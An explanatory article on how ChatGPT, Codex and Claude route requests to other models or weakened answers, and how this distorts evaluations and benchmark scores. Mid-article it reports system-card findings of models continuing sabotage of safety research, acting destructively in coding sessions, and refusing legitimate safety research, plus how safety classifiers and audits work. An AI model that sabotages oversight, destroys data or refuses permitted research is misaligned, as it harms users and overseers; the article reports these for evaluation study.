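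A test of a model covers how long it decides to reason, but if a router makes that decision, testers need to include the router in the test.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic reasoning for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, so they had to turn reasoning on themselves. The router had reportedly raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent. The change made it easier to know which model would answer, but someone with a difficult medical question who didn't know about the option would now get the fast model's answer.

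Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved the control for it into a settings menu, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. As of June, ChatGPT could still pass a complex request to the Thinking model when a user had chosen Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. These automatic switches didn't count toward the user's limit on Thinking messages. If the reasoning was brief, ChatGPT might not show that it had happened.

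An organization's administrators could also use a setting to redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini, according to OpenAI's help pages for business customers. Two employees of different companies could therefore ask the same question with the same option selected and get answers from different models.

The amount of reasoning could also change while the model stayed the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It also accidentally shortened a third setting, Extended, which people chose when they wanted more reasoning. OpenAI restored Extended to its original level on February 4. Anyone who tested Extended between those dates was testing it with less reasoning than OpenAI intended.

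In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 to make the tone of its quick answers and its longer reasoning more alike. It wanted a move to higher effort to feel like the model taking more time, not changing modes. This probably makes ChatGPT more pleasant to use, but it also removes a clue that helped people notice automatic switches, such as the ones the GPT-4o users complained about.

On September 14, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for subscribers to its main individual plans, Plus and Pro. It said ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety.

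### A fallback model that nobody could select

The mini models that ChatGPT switches to when users reach their usage limits have received less attention than the router. As of June 2026, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours. After that, ChatGPT continued the conversation with a smaller model until the limit reset.

On July 6, OpenAI replaced this smaller model, GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, with GPT-5.5 Instant Mini. The new model did not appear in ChatGPT's list of models, and people reached it only by using up their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant or the Auto option. The change did not affect the API or Codex.

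The release note describes the new model as better at following what a user wants, adjusting its tone and avoiding repetition. It also mentions "fewer factual issues" in testing, but gives no numbers, reports no safety evaluation and refers to no system card. The GPT-5 system card at least covered gpt-5-main-mini in its appendix.

This arrangement makes independent testing difficult. Evaluators usually send thousands of prompts through an API, where they can specify a model and record its settings. To test GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, they would have had to use up an account's allowance, send their prompts before the allowance reset, and then repeat the process. They would also have needed to confirm that the mini model was answering. Starting a new conversation for each prompt would still miss the most common situation, in which the mini model continues a long conversation written by a larger one.

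Heavy users were the most likely to be switched to this model. They may include people who talk to ChatGPT for hours at a time, for whom OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance seem most relevant. Good results on those tests for GPT-5.5 Instant would not show how the model that replaced it after message 160 behaved.

In March, OpenAI had introduced a similar fallback, GPT-5.4 mini, for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outsiders could test this one more easily, without first using up a paid allowance, because Free and Go users could get the same model by turning on the Thinking feature.

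The July fallback, which applied when users reached their message limit, soon became less important. In August, OpenAI began moving Free and Go users to GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and inexpensive model, and promised them unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse.

### Rerouting in Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and testing software. It could also find and exploit security flaws well enough that OpenAI judged it had crossed a new risk threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming in Codex, but that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let people automate its use at scale.

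The same cybersecurity skills help defenders find flaws and attackers exploit them, and a request often looks the same in either case. OpenAI therefore made access depend partly on who was asking. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trial program for people doing defensive work. For everyone else, safety classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity, and OpenAI warned that these might also affect legitimate developers and security professionals.

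Codex could send a flagged user's work to an older, less capable model instead of refusing it. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model*, an automated news summary, identifies that model as GPT-5.2.

At first, Codex did not tell people when this happened. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, a user quoted the company's promise to "add notifications in all of our Codex surfaces" about the rerouting. Until those notifications arrived, a programmer could select GPT-5.3-Codex, get worse code from GPT-5.2 and conclude that the new model was disappointing.

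Some of the flags were mistakes. Users on the forum complained that the system had taken the model away from people whose work had nothing to do with attacks. One accused OpenAI of using "false triggers about cybersecurity" to force people to verify their identity. A more ordinary explanation is that a bug, which OpenAI appears to have fixed, flagged some users who should have passed. The complaints suggest that a flag could last longer than a single request, because users described having to verify themselves before they could use GPT-5.3-Codex again. A mistaken flag that lasts disrupts a programmer's work much more than one weak answer does.

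Silent rerouting is a particular problem for people who evaluate cybersecurity skills, because their test questions are exactly the kind that a classifier should flag. Suppose GPT-5.3-Codex would solve 60 percent of a set of security tasks and GPT-5.2 would solve 40 percent. If Codex silently sends 30 percent of the tasks to GPT-5.2, and those tasks are no harder than the rest, the tester will record a score of

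0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 percent

and attribute it to GPT-5.3-Codex. Nothing in the result would reveal the mixture. The tester would underestimate what the model could do for an approved user, or for an attacker whose requests escaped the classifier. With full API access closed at launch, there was also no easy way to check the score by another route.

In the API, OpenAI handles flagged activity differently. It may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. The company expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic and acknowledges that the checks sometimes flag legitimate research. The document now covers the newer models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

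Losing access is more disruptive than getting a weaker answer, but it is easier to detect. In their tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Davidovich and colleagues could count the interrupted trials and decide how to treat them in their analysis because OpenAI's screen stopped them openly. If another model had finished the tasks without any notice, those trials would have looked like ordinary successes and failures.

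### How ChatGPT routes requests now

With GPT-6, the choice between a fast model and a reasoning model has mostly become a choice of effort level for one model. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI began giving paying users GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chat, with Instant, Medium, High and Extra High as its effort levels. OpenAI has thus largely carried out the plan in the GPT-5 card to combine the fast and reasoning models, though the highest level, Pro, still uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

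Users now have more control over the reasoning level. In 2025, writing "think hard about this" could lead the router to choose the reasoning model. According to the October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, asking ChatGPT to think harder no longer changes the level for Plus or Pro users. The Business plan still has a form of automatic reasoning. A setting called Higher intelligence controls whether ChatGPT adds reasoning when a user selects Instant.

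Several other rules still determine which model answers. The late-November version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes these:

| Situation in ordinary chat | Model that answers |
|---|---|
| A paying user selects GPT-6 at any level below Pro | GPT-6 Sol |
| A paying user selects "Latest" after the newest update has arrived | GPT-6.2 |
| A user on the $200 Pro plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Thinking, at Medium |
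| A user reaches a limit on Thinking | Possibly "another available model," which OpenAI doesn't name |
| A Free or Go user sends a message, with or without the Think option | GPT-5.6 Luna |

The "Latest" option is convenient for most people, but it is a poor label for a test result because it refers to different models at different times. OpenAI moved people who had selected it from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 and then, as the update reached them, to GPT-6.2, while people who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed with it. Selecting a model by name works only until OpenAI retires that model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with newer models, whose context then included GPT-5.1's replies.

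OpenAI's public pages list different models for free users. The October 7 release note lists GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go, with a rollout starting the next day, but the help article from late November still lists GPT-5.6 Luna. One page may be out of date, or the rollout may have been slow. Readers can't tell from these pages which model's safety results apply to the free version of ChatGPT.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models automatically for safety. In October, OpenAI still stated in its help article that ChatGPT could do this, but the late-November version omits that sentence. OpenAI's release notes through November 30 don't announce an end to the practice, so it may well continue.

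## Claude Fable 5 and its fallback to another model

Users of ChatGPT and Codex sometimes had to work out for themselves that a different model had answered. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced most of its model switching. It said that requests on certain topics would go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that users would see a notice each time. The announcement left out one safeguard that worked without any notice, which Anthropic had to change within two days.

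Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5 only to approved organizations, starting with partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defenders of critical software. Anthropic believed that without safeguards the model could do serious damage, for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks.

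Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it used broad classifiers that it knew would flag some harmless requests. It sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, so a person whose harmless question triggered a classifier would usually still get a useful answer.

### What triggers the switch and where it happens

The classifiers described in the launch announcement covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic set the biology classifier to flag most requests about biology or chemistry, so even a student with a genetics assignment could have received an answer from Opus.

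In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The rate probably varies widely between users. A biologist might see a fallback in almost every session, while a novelist might never see one.

What happens to a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model. Anthropic sets out these rules in the system card:

| Route to Fable 5 | What happens to a flagged request | How the switch or refusal appears |
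|---|---|---|
| Website, desktop app or mobile app | The newest Opus model answers | A notice names the model |
| API with default settings | The API refuses | The response gives a category for the refusal |
| API with fallback turned on | A designated fallback model answers | The response records the fallback |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The newest Opus model answers, and users can't change this | The session's record includes the fallback |

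A safety test run through the API would count a refusal as safe, but the app user's safety would depend on what Opus wrote.

In its launch tests of whether Fable 5 could carry out cyberattack tasks, Anthropic used a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus. Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks, and the tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. The result is good evidence that the classifiers blocked access to Fable 5's skills when a user asked directly, but it doesn't show how much help an app user would have received from Opus. Fallback can also affect benchmark scores, because Opus may have answered some of the questions in a test of Fable 5.

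### How Opus 4.8 differs from the model it replaces

Anthropic describes the two models as roughly comparable in alignment, or how well their behavior matches their developer's intentions. But they behaved quite differently on some tests.

In one test, Anthropic took records of coding sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each record off just before the destructive act and had different models continue from there. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to do wider damage, for example to a shared database rather than one programmer's code. Such behavior was still rare. Only 1 to 2 percent of sessions were flagged, even though Anthropic had chosen sessions likely to produce it.

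The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models the record of an AI agent that had already started to sabotage safety research. An early version of Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 partly refused to help with legitimate safety research in 15.5 percent of cases, compared with 7.2 percent for Mythos 5.

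Switching to Opus mid-task could therefore make the assistant more careful with a database and less willing to help a safety researcher. An average over many behaviors would not show either change.

### The audit of the model and the audit of the system

In Anthropic's main behavioral audit of Mythos 5, an investigator model set up each scene and played the user, and a judge model scored the conversation from 1 to 10 on several dozen kinds of behavior. Anthropic wrote about 1,450 scenarios, mostly by hand, and had two investigator models pursue each one, for a total of about 2,900 investigations. The scenarios included attempts at misuse, chances for Mythos 5 to misbehave on its own, and routine requests. In some, Mythos 5 could use real tools on an isolated computer.

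These investigations tested the model without its classifiers, so they are evidence of how it behaves when a classifier misses something, not of what a person receives after a switch to another model. They cover deception, recklessness and flattery as well as misuse. Anthropic cautions that the scores depend heavily on which scenarios it chose and are mainly useful for comparing models. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cooperation with misuse.

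For the smaller audit of about 440 investigations, all on misuse, Anthropic put Fable 5 behind the classifiers it was using in early June and left the fallback on. It used a single investigator model, limited to 50 actions. For comparison, it also tested Opus 4.8 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 behind their own classifiers.

Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse overall than the other models. More than half of its transcripts included a fallback to Opus 4.8, so the result describes a mixture of the two models. It can help someone judge whether the public product is harder to misuse than Opus alone, but not why, because Anthropic did not separate the scores by which model answered. Fable 5's own refusals might account for the improvement, or the fallbacks might have disrupted the investigator's plans.

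The audit also lacks a comparison that would isolate the effect of the fallback. Anthropic would have needed to run Mythos 5 without safeguards on the same scenarios, with the same investigator and the same limit on actions. The main audit can't serve as this comparison because it differed in all three.

A bigger gap is that the smaller audit tested only people trying to cause harm. Under the broad June classifiers, many people who triggered a fallback in ordinary use were probably asking about something harmless. For example, a nurse might ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result and have the conversation moved to Opus. Neither audit tested routine use like this with the fallback on, so they don't show whether Opus would flatter her, invent a fact or lose track of the earlier discussion.

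The number of trials also matters, especially for rare behavior. If a behavior never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, which is roughly 0.7 percent for 440 trials and 0.1 percent for 2,900. Investigations that share a scenario aren't fully independent, so the real limits are somewhat higher.

A record of fallbacks can show which model a test measured. Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated vending businesses, tested Fable 5's conduct toward suppliers and competitors. Anthropic notes that no fallback occurred during the test, so the results all came from Fable 5 itself.

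### The safeguard that gave no notice

The original system card also described a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, the most advanced ones. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) quoted it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic wrote that the safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would continue to answer, but less effectively, instead of falling back to another model.

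Anthropic gave three examples of how it could do this. It could change the prompt before the model processed it, or use a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to a model's internal computation to push its behavior in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

Some news reports incorrectly described Anthropic's original design as a switch to another model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in Fortune's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable 5 "would default to a less capable model." Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting to "a lesser model." The difference matters for detection. An accurate model label on each answer would have revealed the substitution when Codex silently rerouted programmers, but it would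 not have revealed that Anthropic had deliberately weakened an answer from Fable 5.

As in Codex, testers were particularly likely to be affected, because testing how well Fable 5 could design a system for training large models would have meant sending the requests that the safeguard targeted.

Anthropic's reasons for restricting this work differed from its reasons for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the developers it worried about most to ignore the ban. It also told Fortune that it wanted to protect the lead that the United States and its allies hold in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

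Anthropic said it hid the safeguard for reasons of speed and accuracy. It explained in a statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and flag very few people by mistake.

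It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The affected share could be large within those organizations. If they sent all the affected requests, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30 percent of their answers. Companies that develop AI probably send more traffic than average, which would make the share smaller.

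According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling," and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile." Critics worried that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hold back academic research. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to protect its maker's goals.

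Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow the use of AI to improve AI, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The tension he points to is real, because Anthropic used Mythos 5 in its own research. But open access would also benefit developers with weaker safeguards, a worry his argument doesn't address.

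The case against secrecy is stronger. Even if Anthropic's estimate was right, people outside the affected 0.03 percent had no way to know they were unaffected, so any machine-learning engineer who received a poor answer could reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic had caused it. Hiding the safeguard would also have made its errors harder to correct, because people can't report a mistaken flag they never see.

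Anthropic backed down on June 10 and apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In the apps, requests flagged under this safeguard would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, while the API would refuse them and give a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in its changelog, so copies downloaded before and after the revision describe the product differently. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

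Making the safeguard visible seems to have reduced its precision less than Anthropic feared. By September, Anthropic's developer documentation listed frontier model development among the categories with the fewest mistaken flags. Anthropic hasn't published the rates, and it had three months to refine the classifier, so this doesn't prove that a visible safeguard would have worked as well at launch.

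### Narrower triggers and new fallback models

What triggers a fallback has changed several times since June. In early August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company first rewrote the classifier's "constitution," the rules for which content to allow and which to flag, with advice from internal and external experts. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier caused about 85 percent fewer biology-related fallbacks.

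Fable 5 can now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, because the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, and these requests now go to it instead of Opus 4.8.

A biology test of Fable 5 from June is therefore hard to compare with one from September, even if Fable 5's weights stayed the same. In June, Opus 4.8 would have answered most of the questions in the app. In September, Fable 5 would have answered many more of them, and Opus 5 the rest. For a while, the result could also depend on where the tester bought access, because Anthropic updated its own products first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow.

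Anthropic's newer Opus models have fallbacks of their own. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, two help articles, give the following rules for the apps:

| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
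| Biology that could serve medicine or weapons | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Distillation | An Opus model | Refusal | Refusal |

At launch, Anthropic planned to send flagged requests to the most recent Opus model. But cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, presumably because Opus 5 is better at hacking. Anthropic therefore judges Opus 5 safe enough to answer flagged biology questions but not flagged hacking questions. When someone selects Opus 5 directly, cybersecurity requests can also fall back to Opus 4.8.

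These rules don't guarantee that two people get the same treatment. Anthropic writes that its work to reduce mistaken flags on Opus 5 and 5.5 includes considering "account trust signals". A tester with a new account may get different results than a long-standing customer would.

Developers who turn on fallback in the API can name up to three models to try in order, or let Anthropic choose one for each category of refusal. Letting Anthropic choose is easier, but Anthropic doesn't publish the full list of choices and can change them. A developer who has tested a particular fallback model would do better to name it. But if the fallback model is overloaded or over its usage limit, the API returns the original refusal, so whether a request gets an answer can depend on when it is sent.

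### Conversations that stay with the second model

Once Claude's apps switch to the fallback model, they stay on it for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, whereas ChatGPT's safety router chose a model for each message. Claude's apps show the name of the model that wrote each answer.

One flagged message can therefore change which model answers many harmless ones. If a classifier flags the tenth of a user's 40 messages, and the user doesn't change the setting, the fallback model will write the last 31 answers. Anthropic's launch figure, less than 5 percent of sessions, doesn't measure the share of answers that came from Opus. That share could be higher than 5 percent if long conversations are more likely to trigger a fallback, or much lower if most fallbacks happen near the end of a conversation.

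Switching back to Fable 5 may not work, because the flagged message is still part of the conversation and the classifier may flag it again. Users can turn off automatic switching in their settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they decide whether to edit the message or send it to a less capable model. This setting is useful for a tester who wants to be sure every answer came from Fable 5.

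The API has a similar memory, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. After a fallback, it sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour, provided the developer keeps fallback turned on. This avoids paying for a refusal at every turn. But Anthropic doesn't guarantee it, and requests may go to the original model again at any time. In a long test, a break of about an hour could change which model answers the next question.

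Sticky routing can also cause testers to undercount the second model's answers. The API adds a marker where one model hands over to another, but later answers have no marker because no model has refused anything. In the conversation of 40 messages, a program that counted markers could find one fallback even though the second model had written 31 answers. Testers need to record the name of the model that served each response instead.

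### Switches caused by text the user did not write

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, search results, material from connected services such as email, and Claude's memory (the notes it keeps from earlier conversations). Any of these can trigger a fallback.

If an office manager asks Fable 5 to summarize a folder of reports, and one of them describes a computer intrusion in technical detail, Opus 4.8 might write the summary. The manager could not have predicted the switch from the wording of the request, which was harmless. An agent that reads hundreds of pages during a long task is more likely to encounter such a passage.

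Fallback makes results harder to reproduce. Two people can type identical prompts and get different models because their files or saved memories differ. A test that uses web search may trigger a fallback on Monday and not on Friday because the search results have changed. Safety tests that use short prompts in an empty account will probably underestimate how often fallbacks happen in practice.

### Later audits with fallback switched on

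Anthropic has continued to test its models with the fallback on, and has widened those tests beyond misuse. These are the approximate numbers of investigations in three of its system cards from 2026:

| System card | Main audit | Audit with safeguards and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | 2,900 | 440, misuse only |
| Opus 5, July | 3,200 | 1,000, from the standard audit |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | 4,100 | 720, conversations only |

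In the July audit, Anthropic made the comparison that was missing in June, between Opus 5 alone and the whole system, and found that the safeguards made several scores slightly worse. For example, the whole system was more willing than Opus 5 alone to help with forbidden hacking, although it still did better than earlier models. Anthropic's explanation is that each fallback switched the conversation to Opus 4.8, which behaved worse than Opus 5 on almost every measure.

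Anthropic still considers the whole system safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and its help is less useful to an attacker. The argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence about how often each model helps with dangerous requests and how harmful that help is. Suppose Opus 5 would help with 1 in 100 dangerous requests and Opus 4.8 with 2 in 100. The fallback would then reduce the expected harm only if help from Opus 4.8 were less than half as harmful. As Anthropic acknowledges, the audit mainly measures willingness to help, so the claim about harm depends on separate tests of what each model can do. Opus 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, which supports Anthropic's case, but those tests don't measure how much harm each model's help would cause.

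In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with two fallback models. Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 handled those about biology or AI development. This setup matched the rules in the apps more closely than the June audit, which used Opus 4.8 as the only fallback. The fallbacks again made several scores slightly worse.

The 720 scenarios were less realistic in their use of tools, because they had no working computers and the investigator model made up the contents of files and search results. The main audit did include sessions on isolated computers, some based on real work inside Anthropic, but it ran without the fallback. Anthropic also lists very long tasks and teams of agents among the weak points of its audits, and agents doing that kind of work read a lot of text that no user typed.

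## How outside evaluators scored Claude Fable 5

Anthropic could test the model with and without its safeguards, but most outside evaluators had only the public version, Fable 5. When they ran it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, its classifiers flagged some of them. The flagged questions were either answered by Opus 4.8 or left unanswered, so the evaluators had to decide how to count them in Fable 5's score.

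### Three ways to score a flagged question

| Score | What happens to a flagged question | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | Opus 4.8 answers, and its answer counts | How well the product does with fallback on |
| Strict | It counts as a failure | How much of the test Fable 5 completes without help |
| Fable-only | The evaluator leaves it out | How well Fable 5 does on questions its classifiers allow |

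Suppose the classifiers flag a share f of the questions. Fable 5 gets a share a of the others right, and Opus 4.8 gets a share b of the flagged ones right. The scores are then

blended = (1 − f)a + fb

strict = (1 − f)a

Fable-only = a

The blended and strict scores differ by fb, so the gap widens when the classifiers flag more questions and when Opus answers those questions better. If Opus got every flagged question wrong, the two scores would be equal, however many questions the classifiers flagged.

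None of the three shows what the model could do on the whole test without classifiers. Someone estimating the danger if the classifiers failed would need to test Mythos 5, which only approved organizations could use.

Evaluators could end up with a strict or a blended score without choosing it. The API refused flagged requests by default, which produced a strict score. Evaluators who used Claude Code, Anthropic's program for software work, got a blended score because it switched to Opus automatically. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus.

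The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 with Claude Code on 200 security-related coding tasks. It reports in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype* that the model worked on them "without a single content-policy block." A fallback to another model isn't a block, so this count alone doesn't establish that Fable 5 wrote all the code.

### Blended scores on the Intelligence Index

Before Fable 5 was released, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested it with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The two models together scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. This put Fable 5 first, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model from another company.

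The system fell back to Opus on about 8 percent of the tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was 9 percent on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis separately reported a rate of only 2 percent on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. Anthropic reported fallback in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that figure describes ordinary traffic, which probably contains fewer questions about advanced biology than these benchmarks.

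A blended score suits a customer who plans to leave fallback on. It could mislead someone who wants to know how good Fable 5 itself is, but the effect here was probably small. With fallback on, Fable 5 scored 53 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, while Opus 4.8 alone scored a little under 46 percent. If Opus got about 45 percent of the diverted questions right, it contributed four of the 53 points. Fable 5 would then score about 49 percent if the diverted questions were counted as wrong and about 54 percent if they were left out, so it would beat Opus by all three methods.

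### Two scores from Vals AI

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic work, found that the API refused many biology and cybersecurity questions, so the company retried refused questions on Opus 4.8 (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). This mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

The DeepLearning.AI article also gives strict scores, which count refusals as failures. On the Vals Index, the company's combined score, Fable 5's result fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent under strict scoring. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, its result fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, which moved it from second place to 94th.

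Together, the two figures suggest that Fable 5 is better at science than its strict score indicates. The gap between them is the share of questions that Opus answered correctly, about 38 in every 100, so the classifiers flagged at least that many. They flagged at most about 44, because Fable 5 answered nearly 56 correctly. Fable 5 therefore got between 89 and 100 percent right on the questions it was allowed to answer.

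A student who uses the API without fallback would get no answer to about two in five such questions, which the strict score reflects. The blended score is the relevant one for a student with fallback on.

### Tasks that changed hands in Agents' Last Exam

One model usually produces each answer in a test made of separate questions, but in a long task Fable 5 may do part of the work before Opus takes over. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on professional projects such as parsing financial filings and designing circuit boards. An agent works on a virtual computer with the necessary software, and a program usually checks the finished files. The pass rate is the share of tasks that earn full credit.

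Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0 percent of the public tasks, and Opus 4.8 in the same program passed 15.8 percent. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 24.0 percent. Across five programs, GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1 and 24.0 percent, so its two-point lead over Fable 5 may be due as much to Codex as to the model.

The DeepLearning.AI article splits Fable 5's result into a pass rate of 22.8 percent on "untouched" tasks, which the model completed alone, and 17.6 percent on tasks where a safeguard had diverted some or all of the work to Opus.

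The classifiers chose the diverted tasks by their content, so the two groups cover different subjects, and scores on this test vary widely by subject. Sun and colleagues report average scores, including partial credit, of roughly 55 to 85 percent in computational mathematics and below 25 percent in education. Fable 5 might have done worse on the diverted tasks even if it had finished them all, so the results don't show that each switch lowered the score by about five percentage points.

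Task length may also separate the groups. An agent on a long task reads more files, and each can trigger a classifier. The biology software company LatchBio tested the later Fable 5.1 and reported in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that, on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens before the refusal. If longer tasks are also harder, the untouched group will contain more of the easy tasks.

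The 17.6 percent isn't a score for Opus either, because Opus sometimes took over tasks that Fable 5 had begun. A fairer comparison would test other models on the same two groups of tasks, and the article partly does this. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0 percent of all tasks and 23.8 percent of, apparently, the untouched ones. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent in both cases. This suggests that the diverted tasks weren't much harder for those two models, though it doesn't show how Fable 5 would have done on them.

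The number of diverted tasks is uncertain. The article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks. If all of those went into the diverted group, the combined pass rate would be

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0 percent

rather than 22.0. The published rates imply that about 15 percent were diverted. With about 150 public tasks, the diverted group would contain between 23 and 53 of them, and one more success would raise its pass rate by two to four points.

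### Why ARC Prize did not test Fable 5 at launch

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests. In June 2026, it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of a separate rule that required all users to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.

ARC Prize tests advanced models on a semi-private set of questions. Testing sends the questions to outside companies' servers, so ARC Prize requires every company it tests to agree not to retain them. If the questions leaked into training data, a high score might reflect memory instead of reasoning. ARC Prize withheld its questions from Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing them over. Some other evaluators also withheld their private questions.

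Turning fallback off would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic's rule covered every prompt, flagged or not. Fallback also doesn't seem to rule out a verified test. In July, ARC Prize tested Opus 5, which can fall back to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity requests. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores of 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2 percent on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Given its usual requirement, ARC Prize presumably had an agreement that Anthropic wouldn't keep the test questions.

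Retention rules may lead evaluators to use public questions, which are more likely to have been in the model's training data. This can make a Fable 5 benchmark result uncertain even if Opus answered none of the questions.

### What Inspect records

Evaluators can calculate all three scores from a single run if they know which model wrote each answer. For each response, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, now records the model that the tester requested and the one that answered, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains. Inspect also counts the fallbacks for each test question and labels them in its log viewer.

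When sticky routing keeps a conversation on the fallback model, the log includes the later answers even though they are unmarked. Inspect records each one as a fallback with an empty list of handoffs, so an analyst can tell the request that caused the switch from those that followed it.

If a tester hasn't turned fallback on, Inspect normally sends a refusal to be scored like any other answer. The refusal typically gets a zero, which the documentation calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task." Testers can set Inspect to treat refusals as errors instead. By default, the first error stops the whole run, but testers can have Inspect record the failed question and continue.

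A strict score can depend on the agent program. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refused step three times by default, while another doesn't retry at all. The model that grades the answers can also refuse or fall back. Inspect includes the grader's fallbacks in its count for each question, so testers need to check which model switched before they remove a question from a Fable-only score.

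Once a fallback model has answered, Anthropic's API no longer gives the category of the original refusal, so Inspect can't recover it. A log may show that Opus answered 40 questions but not how many were flagged for biology and how many for cybersecurity. The missing category also makes some cost estimates too low, because Anthropic charges for only some kinds of refusal. A tester could resend the flagged questions with fallback off to get the categories, though the classifiers might give different results the second time.

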